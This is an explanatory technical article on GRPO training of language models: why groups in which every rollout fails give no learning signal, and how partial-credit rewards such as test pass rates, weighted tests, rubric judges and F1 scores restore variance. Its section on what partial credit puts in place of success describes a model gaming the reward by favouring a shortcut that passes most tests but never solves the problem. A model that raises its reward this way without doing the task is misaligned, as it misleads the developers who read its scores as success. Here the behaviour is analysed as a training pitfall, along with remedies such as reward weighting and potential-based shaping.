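# Partial credit for all-fail groups in group-relative policy optimization

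## Why a group of failed answers teaches GRPO nothing

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models. Developers use it mostly on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics problems with known results or programming exercises with tests. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, the program scores them, and GRPO makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

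If every answer in the group is wrong and scores zero, no answer is above or below the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem. This happens most often on the hardest problems, where the model has the most left to learn. One response is partial credit, a reward that can give different scores to different wrong answers. Whether that helps depends on what an all-wrong group lacks, and we can mostly work that out from the arithmetic of a single training step.

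### One training step

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts, whereas ordinary training gives it texts to copy. With a *verifiable* reward, an automatic checker assigns the score, rather than a human rater or a second model that imitates human raters. The usual reward is binary. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 1 to a response that contained the correct final answer and 0 to any other, so a derivation with one slip in its last line would score the same as gibberish.

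GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the technical report on a mathematics model by the Chinese company DeepSeek. For one problem, a step runs like this:

1. The current model samples $G$ complete answers, called rollouts. Together they form a group. *DeepSeekMath* used $G = 64$; 8 and 16 are common choices now.
2. The checker gives each rollout a reward $R_i$.
3. The trainer subtracts the group's mean reward, which serves as the baseline.
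4. It divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards (standard-deviation scaling).
5. It changes the model's weights so that each rollout becomes more or less likely, in proportion to the number from step 4.

That number is the advantage. Write $\mu$ for the group's mean reward and $\sigma$ for its standard deviation, i.e. the square root of the average squared distance between a reward and $\mu$. Rollout $i$ then gets

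$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

GRPO gives every token of a rollout the same advantage. It takes less compute than PPO, an older algorithm, because it uses the group's mean reward as the expected reward, while PPO trains a second network of similar size to predict it.

Suppose one rollout in a group of 16 is correct. The mean reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the correct rollout has an advantage of +3.87 and each of the fifteen failures has −0.26. If all sixteen fail, every reward equals the mean, so the numerator of every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant $\epsilon$ to the denominator. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that the advantage is then $(c-c)/(0+\epsilon) = 0$ for any common reward $c$. Scoring failures −1 instead of 0 would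 change nothing, because subtracting the mean removes the common reward. The full GRPO loss also multiplies the advantage by a probability ratio and clips the result, but the result is still zero.

An all-fail group can still change the model a little, though not because of anything in the answers' scores. GRPO's original loss contains a second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which grows as the model drifts away from a frozen reference copy of itself. *DeepSeekMath* put this penalty in the loss rather than the reward, with a coefficient of 0.04, so it still applies when the advantages are zero. Xin (2026) therefore warns in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* against equating a zero advantage with a zero gradient. But the penalty only pulls the model back toward the reference copy, regardless of which failed answer came closest to being correct. Many recent runs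 omit it. Liu and colleagues set it to zero, arguing that a rule-based checker, unlike a learned reward model, stays accurate however far the model drifts. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that many reasoning codebases have switched it off.

Some trainers also add an entropy bonus, which keeps the model's choice of words varied. The bonus still applies when every answer fails, and it might make an unusual correct answer more likely. But as He and colleagues point out, it does not depend on the rewards, so it cannot favour one failed answer over another.

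Two close relatives of GRPO also provide no training signal from an all-fail group. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which *Back to Basics* (2024) applied to training on human preferences, uses the mean reward of the *other* $G-1$ rollouts as each rollout's baseline and does not divide by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which Liu and colleagues proposed, keeps the group mean but drops the division by $\sigma$, along with a division by answer length that had softened the penalty on long wrong answers. When every rollout scores zero, the baseline is zero in both methods, so every advantage is zero too.

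### How often it happens

Let $p$ be the success rate on one problem: the probability that a single rollout is fully correct. The rollouts are independent draws from the same model, so all $G$ fail with probability $(1-p)^G$ and all succeed with probability $p^G$. With a binary reward, the probability of a zero-advantage group (one in which all rewards are equal) is therefore

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

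| Success rate $p$ | $G=8$ | $G=16$ | $G=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.001 | 99% | 98% | 94% |

At these success rates, nearly all of the probability comes from all-fail groups. Larger groups help a lot at $p = 0.1$ but very little at $p = 0.001$, where quadrupling the number of rollouts lowers the probability only from 98% to 94%.

The probability that a group of $k$ rollouts is not all-fail, meaning that at least one is fully correct, is called pass@k and equals $1-(1-p)^k$. Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues (2026), in *Prompts Live on an Arc*, write the chance of a usable group as pass@G minus $p^G$, where $p^G$ is the chance that every rollout succeeds.

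Real training sets mix easy and hard problems, so plugging their average success rate into the formula underestimates the share of zero-advantage groups. For example, if one problem has $p=0$ and another has $p=1$, every group has zero advantage, but the formula applied to their average of 0.5 predicts almost no such groups at $G=16$. This follows from Jensen's inequality for a convex function, which Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply to GRPO in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*. They also report a zero-advantage rate of 0.69 at $G=4$ in the logs of a Qwen3.5-9B model training on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems.

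Xin found a similar gap. In 24,998 groups of eight answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, about 65% had zero advantages, compared with the 9–10% expected from the average success rate. Xin says that differences in difficulty between problems could explain this without any fault in the checker, though the data don't rule out that correlated checker errors contributed.

Counts like these lump all-fail groups together with all-correct ones. Xin's figures do allow a lower bound. The mean reward was about 0.26. Some 35% of the groups were mixed, and each of those contains at least one success in eight, which accounts for at least 0.04 of the mean. That leaves room for at most 22% all-correct groups, so at least 43% must have been all-fail. (All-fail according to the checker, that is. A correct answer in an odd format can count as a failure.)

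The most detailed figures come from Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. DAPO is a training recipe that includes dynamic sampling, which discards zero-advantage groups and samples other problems to replace them. Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems for which others had recorded how often Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 64 attempts. From those solve rates, they computed that 44% of groups would have zero advantages at $G=8$, 32% at $G=16$ and 17% at $G=64$. Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts gave 43%.

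They describe 11.2% of the problems as silent at every group size: the 4.0% that the model never solved and the 7.2% that it always solved. This is too strong for the never-solved problems, because a problem with $p = 0.01$ fails all 64 attempts about 53% of the time. Some of that 4.0% probably have a small but nonzero success rate, which matters a lot to anyone hoping to train on them.

It is less clear whether zero-advantage groups also hold back the finished model. He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics and found that 28–45% of groups had zero advantage under plain GRPO. Across 245 runs, this rate early in training accounted for about 62% of the variance in final accuracy ($R^2 = 0.617$). But the runs differed in model size, problem difficulty and group size. A small model on hard problems will have many all-fail groups and a low final score,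 so the correlation is weaker evidence of harm than it looks. The rate is still a useful early warning of low final accuracy.

### The size of a step

For binary rewards, Bay and Yearick give an exact formula for how far one group moves the model. Let $k$ of the $G$ rollouts be correct, and let $s_i$ be the gradient of the log-probability of rollout $i$, i.e. the direction in which to change the weights to make that rollout more likely. The standard deviation of $k$ ones and $G-k$ zeros is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. All correct rollouts share the advantage $(1-k/G)/\sigma$ and all incorrect ones share $-(k/G)/\sigma$. Adding up and collecting terms gives

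$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i \hat A_i\, s_i \;=\; \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G},$$

where $\bar s_+$ is the average of $s_i$ over the correct rollouts and $\bar s_-$ the average over the incorrect ones. They call this the group-standard-deviation identity. The step points from the failures toward the successes, and its multiplier is the very number that GRPO divides by. In a group of 16, the multiplier is 0.5 for an even split, 0.24 for a single success, and 0 for none. With no success there is no $\bar s_+$ to point toward either.

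GRPO's step has a factor of $\sigma$ even though GRPO divides by $\sigma$, because with centred rewards the sum over the group has a factor of $\sigma^2$, and the division removes only one $\sigma$. Dr. GRPO skips the division, so its step is $\sigma^2(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$.

Dividing by the standard deviation narrows the relative gap between evenly and unevenly split groups, but the evenly split group still gets the larger step. The step's multiplier is 0.5 for a 4–4 split and 0.33 for a 7–1 split. Without the division, the multipliers would be 0.25 and 0.11. The guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) makes the common claim that nearly decided problems dominate because a 7–1 split has a small standard deviation, and dividing by it inflates the advantages. The division does inflate the individual advantages, but nearly decided problems don't dominate the whole step.

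Bay and Yearick state that the identity covers only binary rewards and the first update after sampling, when the model being updated is still the one that produced the rollouts, and that it leaves out clipping and the KL penalty. Their training run is a simulation in which each "problem" is a single adjustable success probability, so the match they report between predicted and measured zero-advantage rates ($R^2 = 0.999$) mostly confirms the algebra. The identity does not cover partial credit, because partial-credit rewards take more than two values, but equal rewards within a group give zero advantages under any reward function.

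### Uninformative, but not biased

GRPO's treatment of all-fail groups is unbiased in the statistical sense. An estimate is biased if its average over all the samples one might have drawn differs from the true value. Here the natural quantity to estimate is $\nabla p$, the gradient of the success rate $p$, which is the direction that raises $p$ fastest.

Take the version without standard-deviation scaling, whose step is $\sigma^2(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$. Over correct rollouts, $s_i$ averages $\nabla p/p$. Over incorrect ones it averages $-\nabla p/(1-p)$. The difference between the two, in any mixed group, therefore averages

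$$\frac{\nabla p}{p} + \frac{\nabla p}{1-p} = \frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)}.$$

The multiplier $\sigma^2$, averaged over all groups with the zero-advantage ones counted as zeros, comes to $\frac{G-1}{G}\,p(1-p)$. The product is

$$\frac{G-1}{G}\,\nabla p.$$

For $G = 16$, that is 15/16 of the true gradient, in the same direction, so a slightly higher learning rate makes up the difference. Dr. GRPO's advantages are RLOO's multiplied by this same factor, and the RLOO estimator is unbiased.

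The zeros from all-fail groups therefore belong in the average. At $p = 0.001$ and $G=16$, only the 1.6% of groups that contain a success contribute a nonzero gradient, and their gradients are on average 63 times as large as the overall mean. Including the zeros from the other 98% brings the mean down to its correct size. The true gradient equals $p$ times the average of $s_i$ over correct rollouts, so it is small when $p$ is small, and the zero from an all-fail group is close to the right value. In practice, however, a training run has a limited number of rollouts and may never draw one of the rare groups that supply the rest of the gradient.

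*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) appears to contradict this because its theorem covers only groups that contain both a success and a failure. For hard problems, with $p$ below 0.25 and groups of two to eight, it finds that the baseline in these mixed groups is likely to be too high. A mixed group of 16 has a mean of at least 1/16, and at $p = 0.01$ the mean of the mixed groups averages about 0.067, nearly seven times the success rate. Including the all-fail groups, which have a mean of zero, lowers the average to 0.01, so the baseline is unbiased across all groups even though it is too high on average in the mixed ones.

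With standard-deviation scaling, the expected step for each problem still points along $\nabla p$, but the problems no longer count equally. With very large groups, GRPO weights each problem's gradient by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is equivalent to gradient ascent on the sum of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over problems instead of the sum of $p$. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias. The effect is milder with groups of 16, where a problem at $p=0.01$ gets a weight of about 3.7 and one at $p=0.5$ about 1.9. Whether this is a defect depends on whether the goal is the highest average success rate or extra effort on hard problems. Either way, a hard problem gets the extra weight only from groups that contain a success.

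A remedy for all-fail groups therefore has no bias to remove. It can add information that the binary reward lacks, but it may separately introduce a bias. Sampling more rollouts adds information without bias, but takes more compute. Partial credit adds information about which failed answer did better by some finer measure. If that measure favours answers that bring the model no closer to solving the problem, the average step no longer points along $\nabla p$, and sampling more rollouts will not correct it.

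### Exploration

The added information is usually meant to improve exploration, a term with several meanings in reinforcement learning. Here it means the chance that training samples a correct answer it has not sampled before. If all of a problem's groups have failed so far and the model does not change, this chance is pass@k, where $k$ is the number of rollouts the run will still sample for the problem. Training improves exploration to the extent that it raises $p$, the probability that a single rollout is correct, before the first success.

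Liu and colleagues used pass@8 to judge whether untrained models were ready for reinforcement learning. They argued that a model that cannot sample even one correct answer cannot improve, because it gets no reward signal. This is true when the model trains on a single problem with a binary reward. In practice, all problems share one set of weights, so updates from a solvable problem can raise the success rate on an unsolved one. Their own experiments suggest that this happens. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school questions nearly doubled its accuracy on harder tests, although they attributed this to reinforcing skills the model already had.

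Exploration can improve without showing up in accuracy. If the success probability $p$ on a hard problem rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, groups of 16 still fail 98% of the time and the accuracy curve stays flat, but the expected number of rollouts needed for the first success drops from 10,000 to 1,000. Average accuracy can also rise a lot without the model solving any new problems, for example when $p$ goes from 0.3 to 0.9 on problems it could already solve sometimes.

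## Ways to score a failed answer

To get nonzero advantages from an all-fail group, the trainer has to give at least two of the failed answers different rewards. Every partial-credit scheme therefore relies on something that can differ between wrong answers, such as how many tests a program passes or which requirements a text meets. Determining these differences can take much more work than checking whether the answer is correct.

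### Counting the tests a program passes

A programming problem usually comes with a set of tests. Each test runs the program on one input and compares the output with the expected one. Let $s_k$ be 1 if the program passes test $k$ and 0 if it fails. With $K$ tests, the test pass rate is

$$r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k .$$

The binary reward is 1 if the pass rate $r$ is 1, and 0 otherwise. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a reward equal to $r$.

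Suppose the model writes eight programs for a problem with ten tests. None of them is a full pass, and their test pass rates are 0, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. Under the binary reward, all eight rewards are zero, and so are all eight advantages. If the reward is the test pass rate, the group's mean is 0.275 and its standard deviation about 0.277, which gives these advantages:

| Test pass rate | Number of programs | Advantage |
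|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −0.99 |
| 0.2 | 2 | −0.27 |
| 0.5 | 2 | +0.81 |
| 0.8 | 1 | +1.89 |

The update makes the three best programs more likely and the other five less likely. Those five include the two programs that pass two tests each, because their score of 0.2 is below the group's mean.

Here two failures differ only in the number of tests they pass. If the tests for a problem all check much the same thing, a program will tend to pass all of them or none, and the test pass rate is then almost binary. Li and colleagues looked for this in a 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with 16 rollouts per problem, and didn't find it. Among groups with at least two different rewards, 77.5% had three or more, and 47.2% of the programs in those groups had a test pass rate strictly between 0 and 1. These figures exclude groups whose rewards were all equal, so they show how finely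 the test pass rate grades a group that has some variation, but not how many all-fail groups it gives differing rewards.

The test pass rate takes more computing time than a binary reward because it requires running every program on every test, whereas with a binary reward the evaluator can stop at a program's first failed test. *MiMo* (2025), the technical report on a 7-billion-parameter model by the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes rounds of training that each scored thousands of problems, some with hundreds of tests. Xiaomi built a system to run the tests in parallel on dedicated servers, because the graphics processors would otherwise have sat idle waiting for the scores.

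### Which tests, and in what order

Passing five easy tests and passing five hard ones give the same test pass rate. One way to separate them is to weight the tests:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $w_k$ is larger for tests that matter more. Somebody then has to choose the weights.

Xiaomi took the idea from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students that splits each problem into subtasks and awards points for each one. Ordinary problem sets have no subtasks, so *MiMo* groups the tests by difficulty instead. Before training, several models attempt each problem many times, and the share of their programs that pass a test determines its difficulty level. Xiaomi then assigns points to each level.

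*MiMo* has two rules for awarding the points. Number the levels from easiest to hardest, let level $\ell$ have $n_\ell$ tests and be worth $c_\ell$ points, and let $m_\ell$ be the number of its tests that the program passes. The soft scheme divides a level's points equally among its tests:

$$R_{\text{soft}} = \sum_\ell c_\ell\,\frac{m_\ell}{n_\ell}.$$

This is the weighted test pass rate with $w_k = c_\ell/n_\ell$. The strict scheme awards a level's points only if the program passes every test in that level and in all easier levels:

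$$R_{\text{strict}} = \sum_\ell c_\ell \cdot \mathbf{1}[\,m_j = n_j \text{ for all } j \le \ell\,],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Both schemes need all those trial programs, and their test results, before training starts. The difficulty levels also reflect what was hard for the models that wrote the trial programs, which may not be what is hard for the model in training.

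Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RefineRL*, use the order of the tests instead. Their method trains a model to revise its own solutions to programming-contest problems. The evaluator goes through the tests in a fixed order, and $k^*$ is the number of tests the program passes before its first failure. They compare a linear and a squared reward:

$$R_{\text{linear}} = \frac{k^*}{K}, \qquad R_{\text{squared}} = \left(\frac{k^*}{K}\right)^2 .$$

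The linear version is a strict scheme in which every test is a level of its own and all levels are worth the same.

The table applies these rules to the same eight programs, with made-up details added. Tests 1–6 are easy and together worth 0.3 points, tests 7–9 are medium and together worth 0.3, and test 10 is hard and worth 0.4.

| Program | Tests passed | Test pass rate | Soft | Strict | Linear | Squared |
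|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (syntax error) | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (always crashes) | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (wrong output) | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1, 2 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 5, 7 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1–5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 2–5, 7 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1–8 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

The soft scheme gives different scores to programs 4 and 5, and to programs 6 and 7, because a medium test is worth more than an easy one. Under the strict scheme, only program 8 stands out, because it alone passes all the easy tests. It gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38, the same as if it had been the only correct answer under a binary reward.

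Program 7 passes half the tests but scores zero under both *RefineRL* rules because it fails test 1. The zero is sensible if the first test is the simplest, since failing it is probably informative about the program, but it is arbitrary if the tests are in no particular order.

In return, the evaluator can stop early, so these eight programs need 23 test runs instead of 80 (counting one for the program with the syntax error). Stopping early saves the most time on programs that never finish. Fu and colleagues allow each test eight seconds, so a program that hangs on all ten tests would take 80 seconds of processor time under the test pass rate and eight under their rule.

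Squaring changes the spacing between rewards but not the ranking of the programs. Two programs have equal squared rewards exactly when their linear rewards are equal, so both versions give the same number of zero-advantage groups. Passing test $k$, after all the earlier ones, adds $(2k-1)/K^2$ to the squared reward, so with ten tests the first adds 0.01 and the last adds 0.19. In the table, program 8's advantage rises from 2.15 to 2.45 and program 6's falls from 1.10 to 0.63. Fu and colleagues wanted this effect, to keep the model from learning to pass only the early tests, and the squared reward trained the better model in their comparison.

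None of these rules separates programs 1, 2 and 3, although one isn't valid code and another runs without errors but prints the wrong output. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) would separate them by giving some credit for valid syntax, more if the program runs, more again if it produces output, and full credit only if it passes the tests. This adds almost no computation, since the evaluator has to try running the program anyway. The experiment used only 20 prompts per model, and PPO instead of GRPO, so it illustrates the idea more than it tests it.

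### Requirements marked by a judge model

Many tasks have no tests. A good answer to a medical question, for example, can take many forms. Developers can instead write a rubric, which is a list of weighted requirements for the answer to one question. A second language model, the judge, then marks each requirement as met or not.

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, write the reward as

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k m_k - B}{\sum_k w_k - B},$$

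where $m_k$ is 1 if the judge finds requirement $k$ met and $w_k$ is the requirement's weight. If every requirement asks the answer to do something, $B$ is zero and the reward is just a weighted share, like the weighted test pass rate. Some requirements ask the answer to avoid something, such as recommending a dangerous drug, and an empty answer meets those too. $B$ is their total weight, and subtracting it means that an answer earns nothing merely for avoiding mistakes.

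Two failed answers now get different scores if the requirements they meet have different total weights. The judge can also give partial marks for a requirement instead of a yes or no. In Fan and Yoon's own method, the judge gives three scores between 0 and 1 per requirement: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the answer contains the required content at all, and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest of the three becomes the score for that requirement.

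A pass mark gives every failed answer the same score, however close it came to passing. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) used groups of six answers. When the reward required a perfect rubric score, 21 of 6,000 answers earned it. Answers that had earned 92%, 89% and 88% of the rubric's points got zero, the same as the worst answer in the set. At most 21 of the 1,000 groups could contain a successful answer, so at least 97.9% were all-fail. Under two graded versions of the reward, 62.2% of the answers scored above zero, and the paper reports that rewards varied within most groups.

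Answers can still tie. Among the eight programs above, 5 of the 28 pairs (18%) have the same test pass rate. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) compared pairs of answers within groups of eight and found that 5.8% had equal rubric scores on medical questions and 20.6% on science questions. Its own reward, which borrows a statistical method from educational testing, lowered these rates to 3.6% and 19.1%. The choice of questions and rubrics therefore affected the tie rate far more than the change in scoring method did.

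Scoring with rubrics takes more work than running tests. A person or a model has to write a rubric for every question. If a rubric has ten requirements, scoring a group of eight answers takes 80 verdicts. A language model has to read an answer for each verdict, and it can misjudge the answer.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reduce both burdens in *ARBOR*. They train search agents, which look up information over several steps before answering, and keep a small set of requirements for good searching that apply to any question. The judge applies two requirements at a time, picking the better rollout in each pair separately for each requirement. Comparing every pair in a group of eight would take 28 judgments per requirement, so they compare only some pairs, and the number compared grows in proportion to the group's size.

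The requirements deliberately exclude the content of the answers, so two wrong answers are distinguished by the quality of the search that led to each. The method derives requirements by contrasting better answers with worse ones, so an all-fail group can't produce new ones and has to use those derived from other questions.

### How close the final answer comes

Where a problem has a short reference answer, the trainer can measure how much a wrong answer overlaps with it. The usual measure is token-level F1. Precision $P$ is the share of the answer's words (strictly, tokens) that occur in the reference, recall $Q$ is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, and

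$$F_1 = \frac{2PQ}{P+Q}.$$

If the reference is "Nile River", the answer "Amazon River" has $P = Q = 0.5$ and scores 0.5, and "Lake Victoria" scores 0. The answer "Nile" is correct and scores 0.67, but an exact-match checker would give it 0. Some of the credit F1 adds therefore corrects for an overly strict checker rather than giving partial credit for failures, but the wrong answer "Amazon River" gets nearly as much credit as "Nile".

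Scoring answers with F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, takes little extra work because the reference is already available. *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026) describes a run with groups of four in which no answer matched the reference exactly. The task reward stayed at zero for several hundred steps, and the model could earn only up to 0.2 for correct formatting. After a switch to F1, the task reward was 0.23 by step 5, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The paper concludes that F1 preserves the variation within a group at any group size, but this is too strong because four answers that share no word with the reference all score zero.

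Other kinds of output need other measures. *Tev* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks, compares sets of database records by precision and recall, and accepts numbers within a stated tolerance. For a mathematics problem, though, the distance between a wrong answer and the right one is rarely informative. If the right answer is 42, a solution that gives 41 may be no nearer to a correct argument than one that gives 7.

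### Groups that still get no signal

Any of these schemes can give every failed answer in a group the same score. If all eight programs have a syntax error, they pass no tests and all score zero. If they all make the same mistake and fail the same tests, they may all score 0.8, but the model learns no more from that than from eight zeros. A judge can also give every answer the same rubric score.

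Which groups still get equal scores depends partly on the scheme. If eight programs each pass five tests, but not the same five, their test pass rates are equal, though a weighted scheme might score them differently. If all eight fail the first test, both *RefineRL* rewards are zero for every program, however they do on the other tests. The strict *MiMo* scheme also gives every program zero if each fails at least one of the easy tests.

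A requirement or test also adds no training signal if every answer in the group gets the same result on it, even when the total scores vary, because it shifts every reward by the same amount and subtracting the group mean removes that shift. *V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for training models that answer questions about images, computes a separate advantage for each rubric item and likewise finds that an item contributes no gradient when all scored rollouts get the same result on it.

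The formula for binary rewards extends easily to any reward. Let $q_v$ be the probability that one rollout gets the score $v$. All $G$ rollouts get that score with probability $q_v^G$, so the probability of a zero-advantage group is

$$\sum_v q_v^G .$$

If the model's programs scored 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in the same proportions as the eight in the example, all the advantages in a group of eight would be zero only 0.04% of the time. But if 90% of its programs score zero and the rest are spread over many different scores, the probability is about 43%, the same as with a binary reward at a success rate of 0.1. Nearly all of that probability comes from the most common score, so a finer scale helps only if it gives different scores to the programs that now share that one. On problems where most programs don't run, weighting the tests by difficulty will hardly matter, but credit for valid syntax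 might matter a lot.

### Measuring how many groups regain a signal

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, define a simple measure of this, which they call the effective gradient ratio:

$$\eta_R = \Pr_q\!\left[\operatorname{Var}_g R(q, y_g) > 0\right].$$

Here $q$ is a problem from the training set, $y_1, \dots, y_G$ are the rollouts in its group, and $R$ is the reward. $\eta_R$ is the share of problems whose rewards vary within the group, or one minus the share of zero-advantage groups. Comparing $\eta$ under the binary reward and under a partial-credit reward, on the same rollouts, shows how many more groups have varying rewards under partial credit. Groups in which every answer is correct also have no reward variance, so credit for failed answers alone can't raise $\eta_R$ to 1 if the set contains any such groups.

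*SCOPE-RL* applied it to mathematics. Before training, a teacher model that knew the answers broke each problem into a chain of sub-questions with checkable answers, just under four per problem on average in the DAPO-Math collection. During training, Qwen3-8B first tried the original problem eight times. If fewer than half of the attempts were correct, the trainer set them aside and sampled eight new ones from a prompt that listed the sub-questions before the main question. The reward for these was

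$$R = \frac{\beta}{m}\,L + (1-\beta)\,\mathbf{1}[\,L = m \text{ and the main answer is correct}\,],$$

with $\beta = 0.5$, where $m$ is the number of sub-questions and $L$ is how many the model answered correctly before its first error. This is the linear rule from *RefineRL* with sub-answers in place of tests, plus half the reward for finishing the problem. It costs a teacher model's work on every problem and a second set of rollouts for each hard one. All eight rollouts get zero if they all miss the first sub-question.

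Liu, Xu and colleagues plot $\eta$ over the course of training, and the curve for this stage of their method stays above the one for plain GRPO. They don't state the size of the difference in the text. The reward may not account for all of it, because the hard problems also got a new prompt with a list of sub-questions. In a test on 755 problems before training, such lists helped the model reach the right answer, and more correct answers on hard problems would have raised $\eta$ under a binary reward too.

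They did separate the prompt from the reward when they measured final accuracy, averaged over four mathematics and science benchmarks:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 55.80% |
| Sub-questions in the prompt, reward for the main answer only | 57.63% |
| Sub-questions, separate credit for each correct sub-answer | 60.19% |
| Sub-questions, credit up to the first error | 65.86% |

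The new prompt alone accounts for less than two of the ten percentage points. In the last two rows, separate credit trained a weaker model than credit up to the first error, even though only separate credit can give different scores to rollouts that all miss the first sub-question. Which failed answers scored higher seems to have mattered more than how often their scores differed.

In *ARBOR*, the judge's comparisons produced some variance in up to 42% of the groups that would otherwise have had none. In *Tev*, which used a smaller sample, credit for completed stages of a task produced variance in all 24 all-fail groups.

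A nonzero variance guarantees that the model will change, but not that it will improve. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a set of mathematics problems hard enough that 89% of the groups had identical outcomes, almost all of them failures. One version of the training added a reward for estimated progress within each solution. Accuracy rose by 2.6 percentage points without that reward and fell by 1.7 with it. Each version was run only three times, and the interval for the difference just reaches zero, so this is weak evidence that the progress reward did harm, but there is no sign that it helped. This is probably because the progress estimates depended on a second model that solved only 13% of the problems when tested. That model could give different failures different scores, but the scores were unlikely to reflect which failures were closer to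 a solution.

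## What goal partial credit puts in place of success

GRPO raises a model's average reward, whatever the reward measures. With a binary reward, the average over many rollouts is simply the success rate $p$. With partial credit, the average also includes the scores of failed answers. If a full success scores 1 and the failures score $f$ on average, then

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p + (1-p)f .$$

Training can therefore raise the average reward without raising $p$, by producing failures that score better.

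### A strategy that scores well and never succeeds

Suppose a model has two ways to approach a programming problem. Strategy A is a shortcut that handles ordinary inputs but not difficult ones, so its programs always pass 80% of the tests. Strategy B attempts the full algorithm. Its programs pass every test 30% of the time, and otherwise a bug makes them fail every test.

| Strategy | Success rate | Average test pass rate |
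|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If the reward is the test pass rate, A is the better strategy, although it never solves the problem. A full pass scores 1.0 and every A program scores 0.8, but seven out of ten B programs score zero. Working B programs get a positive advantage, but the penalties on the failures outweigh those gains, so B becomes less likely unless the model learns to write the working version more reliably.

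A common compromise is to reward a full pass and add a smaller amount for the test pass rate $r$:

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{full pass}] + \lambda r .$$

Strategy A now averages $0.8\lambda$ and B averages $0.3 + 0.3\lambda$, so B wins only if $\lambda$ is below 0.6. That looks like a comfortable margin, but it depends on how often B succeeds. If B passed all the tests only 1% of the time, $\lambda$ would have to be below about 0.013. The safe weight is thus smallest on the hardest problems, which are the ones that produce all-fail groups. (The group mean and standard deviation also change how much each score counts, so $\lambda$ alone does not settle the matter in GRPO.)

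### Shaping rewards that cancel out

Reinforcement-learning researchers ran into this problem long before language models, in reward shaping, where a trainer adds rewards to guide learning. Grześ (2017) notes in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that early versions often backfired. If an agent was rewarded for entering some region and not penalized for leaving it, its best strategy was to keep re-entering it.

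The standard remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They consider an agent that moves from state to state by choosing actions, and a *policy* is its rule for choosing them. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself. The trainer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which is typically a guess at how promising that state is. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra reward of

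$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The theorem is that adding $F$ leaves the set of best policies unchanged, whatever the potential. There is also a converse: other kinds of added reward may change which policies are best, unless one makes further assumptions about the task.

The proof rests on a sum that telescopes. Over a rollout of $N$ steps, the extra rewards add up to

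$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same for all rollouts from one prompt, so it can't favour any of them. If the process runs forever, with $\gamma$ below 1 and bounded potentials, the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ shrinks to zero. Shaping then changes every policy's expected total by the same constant.

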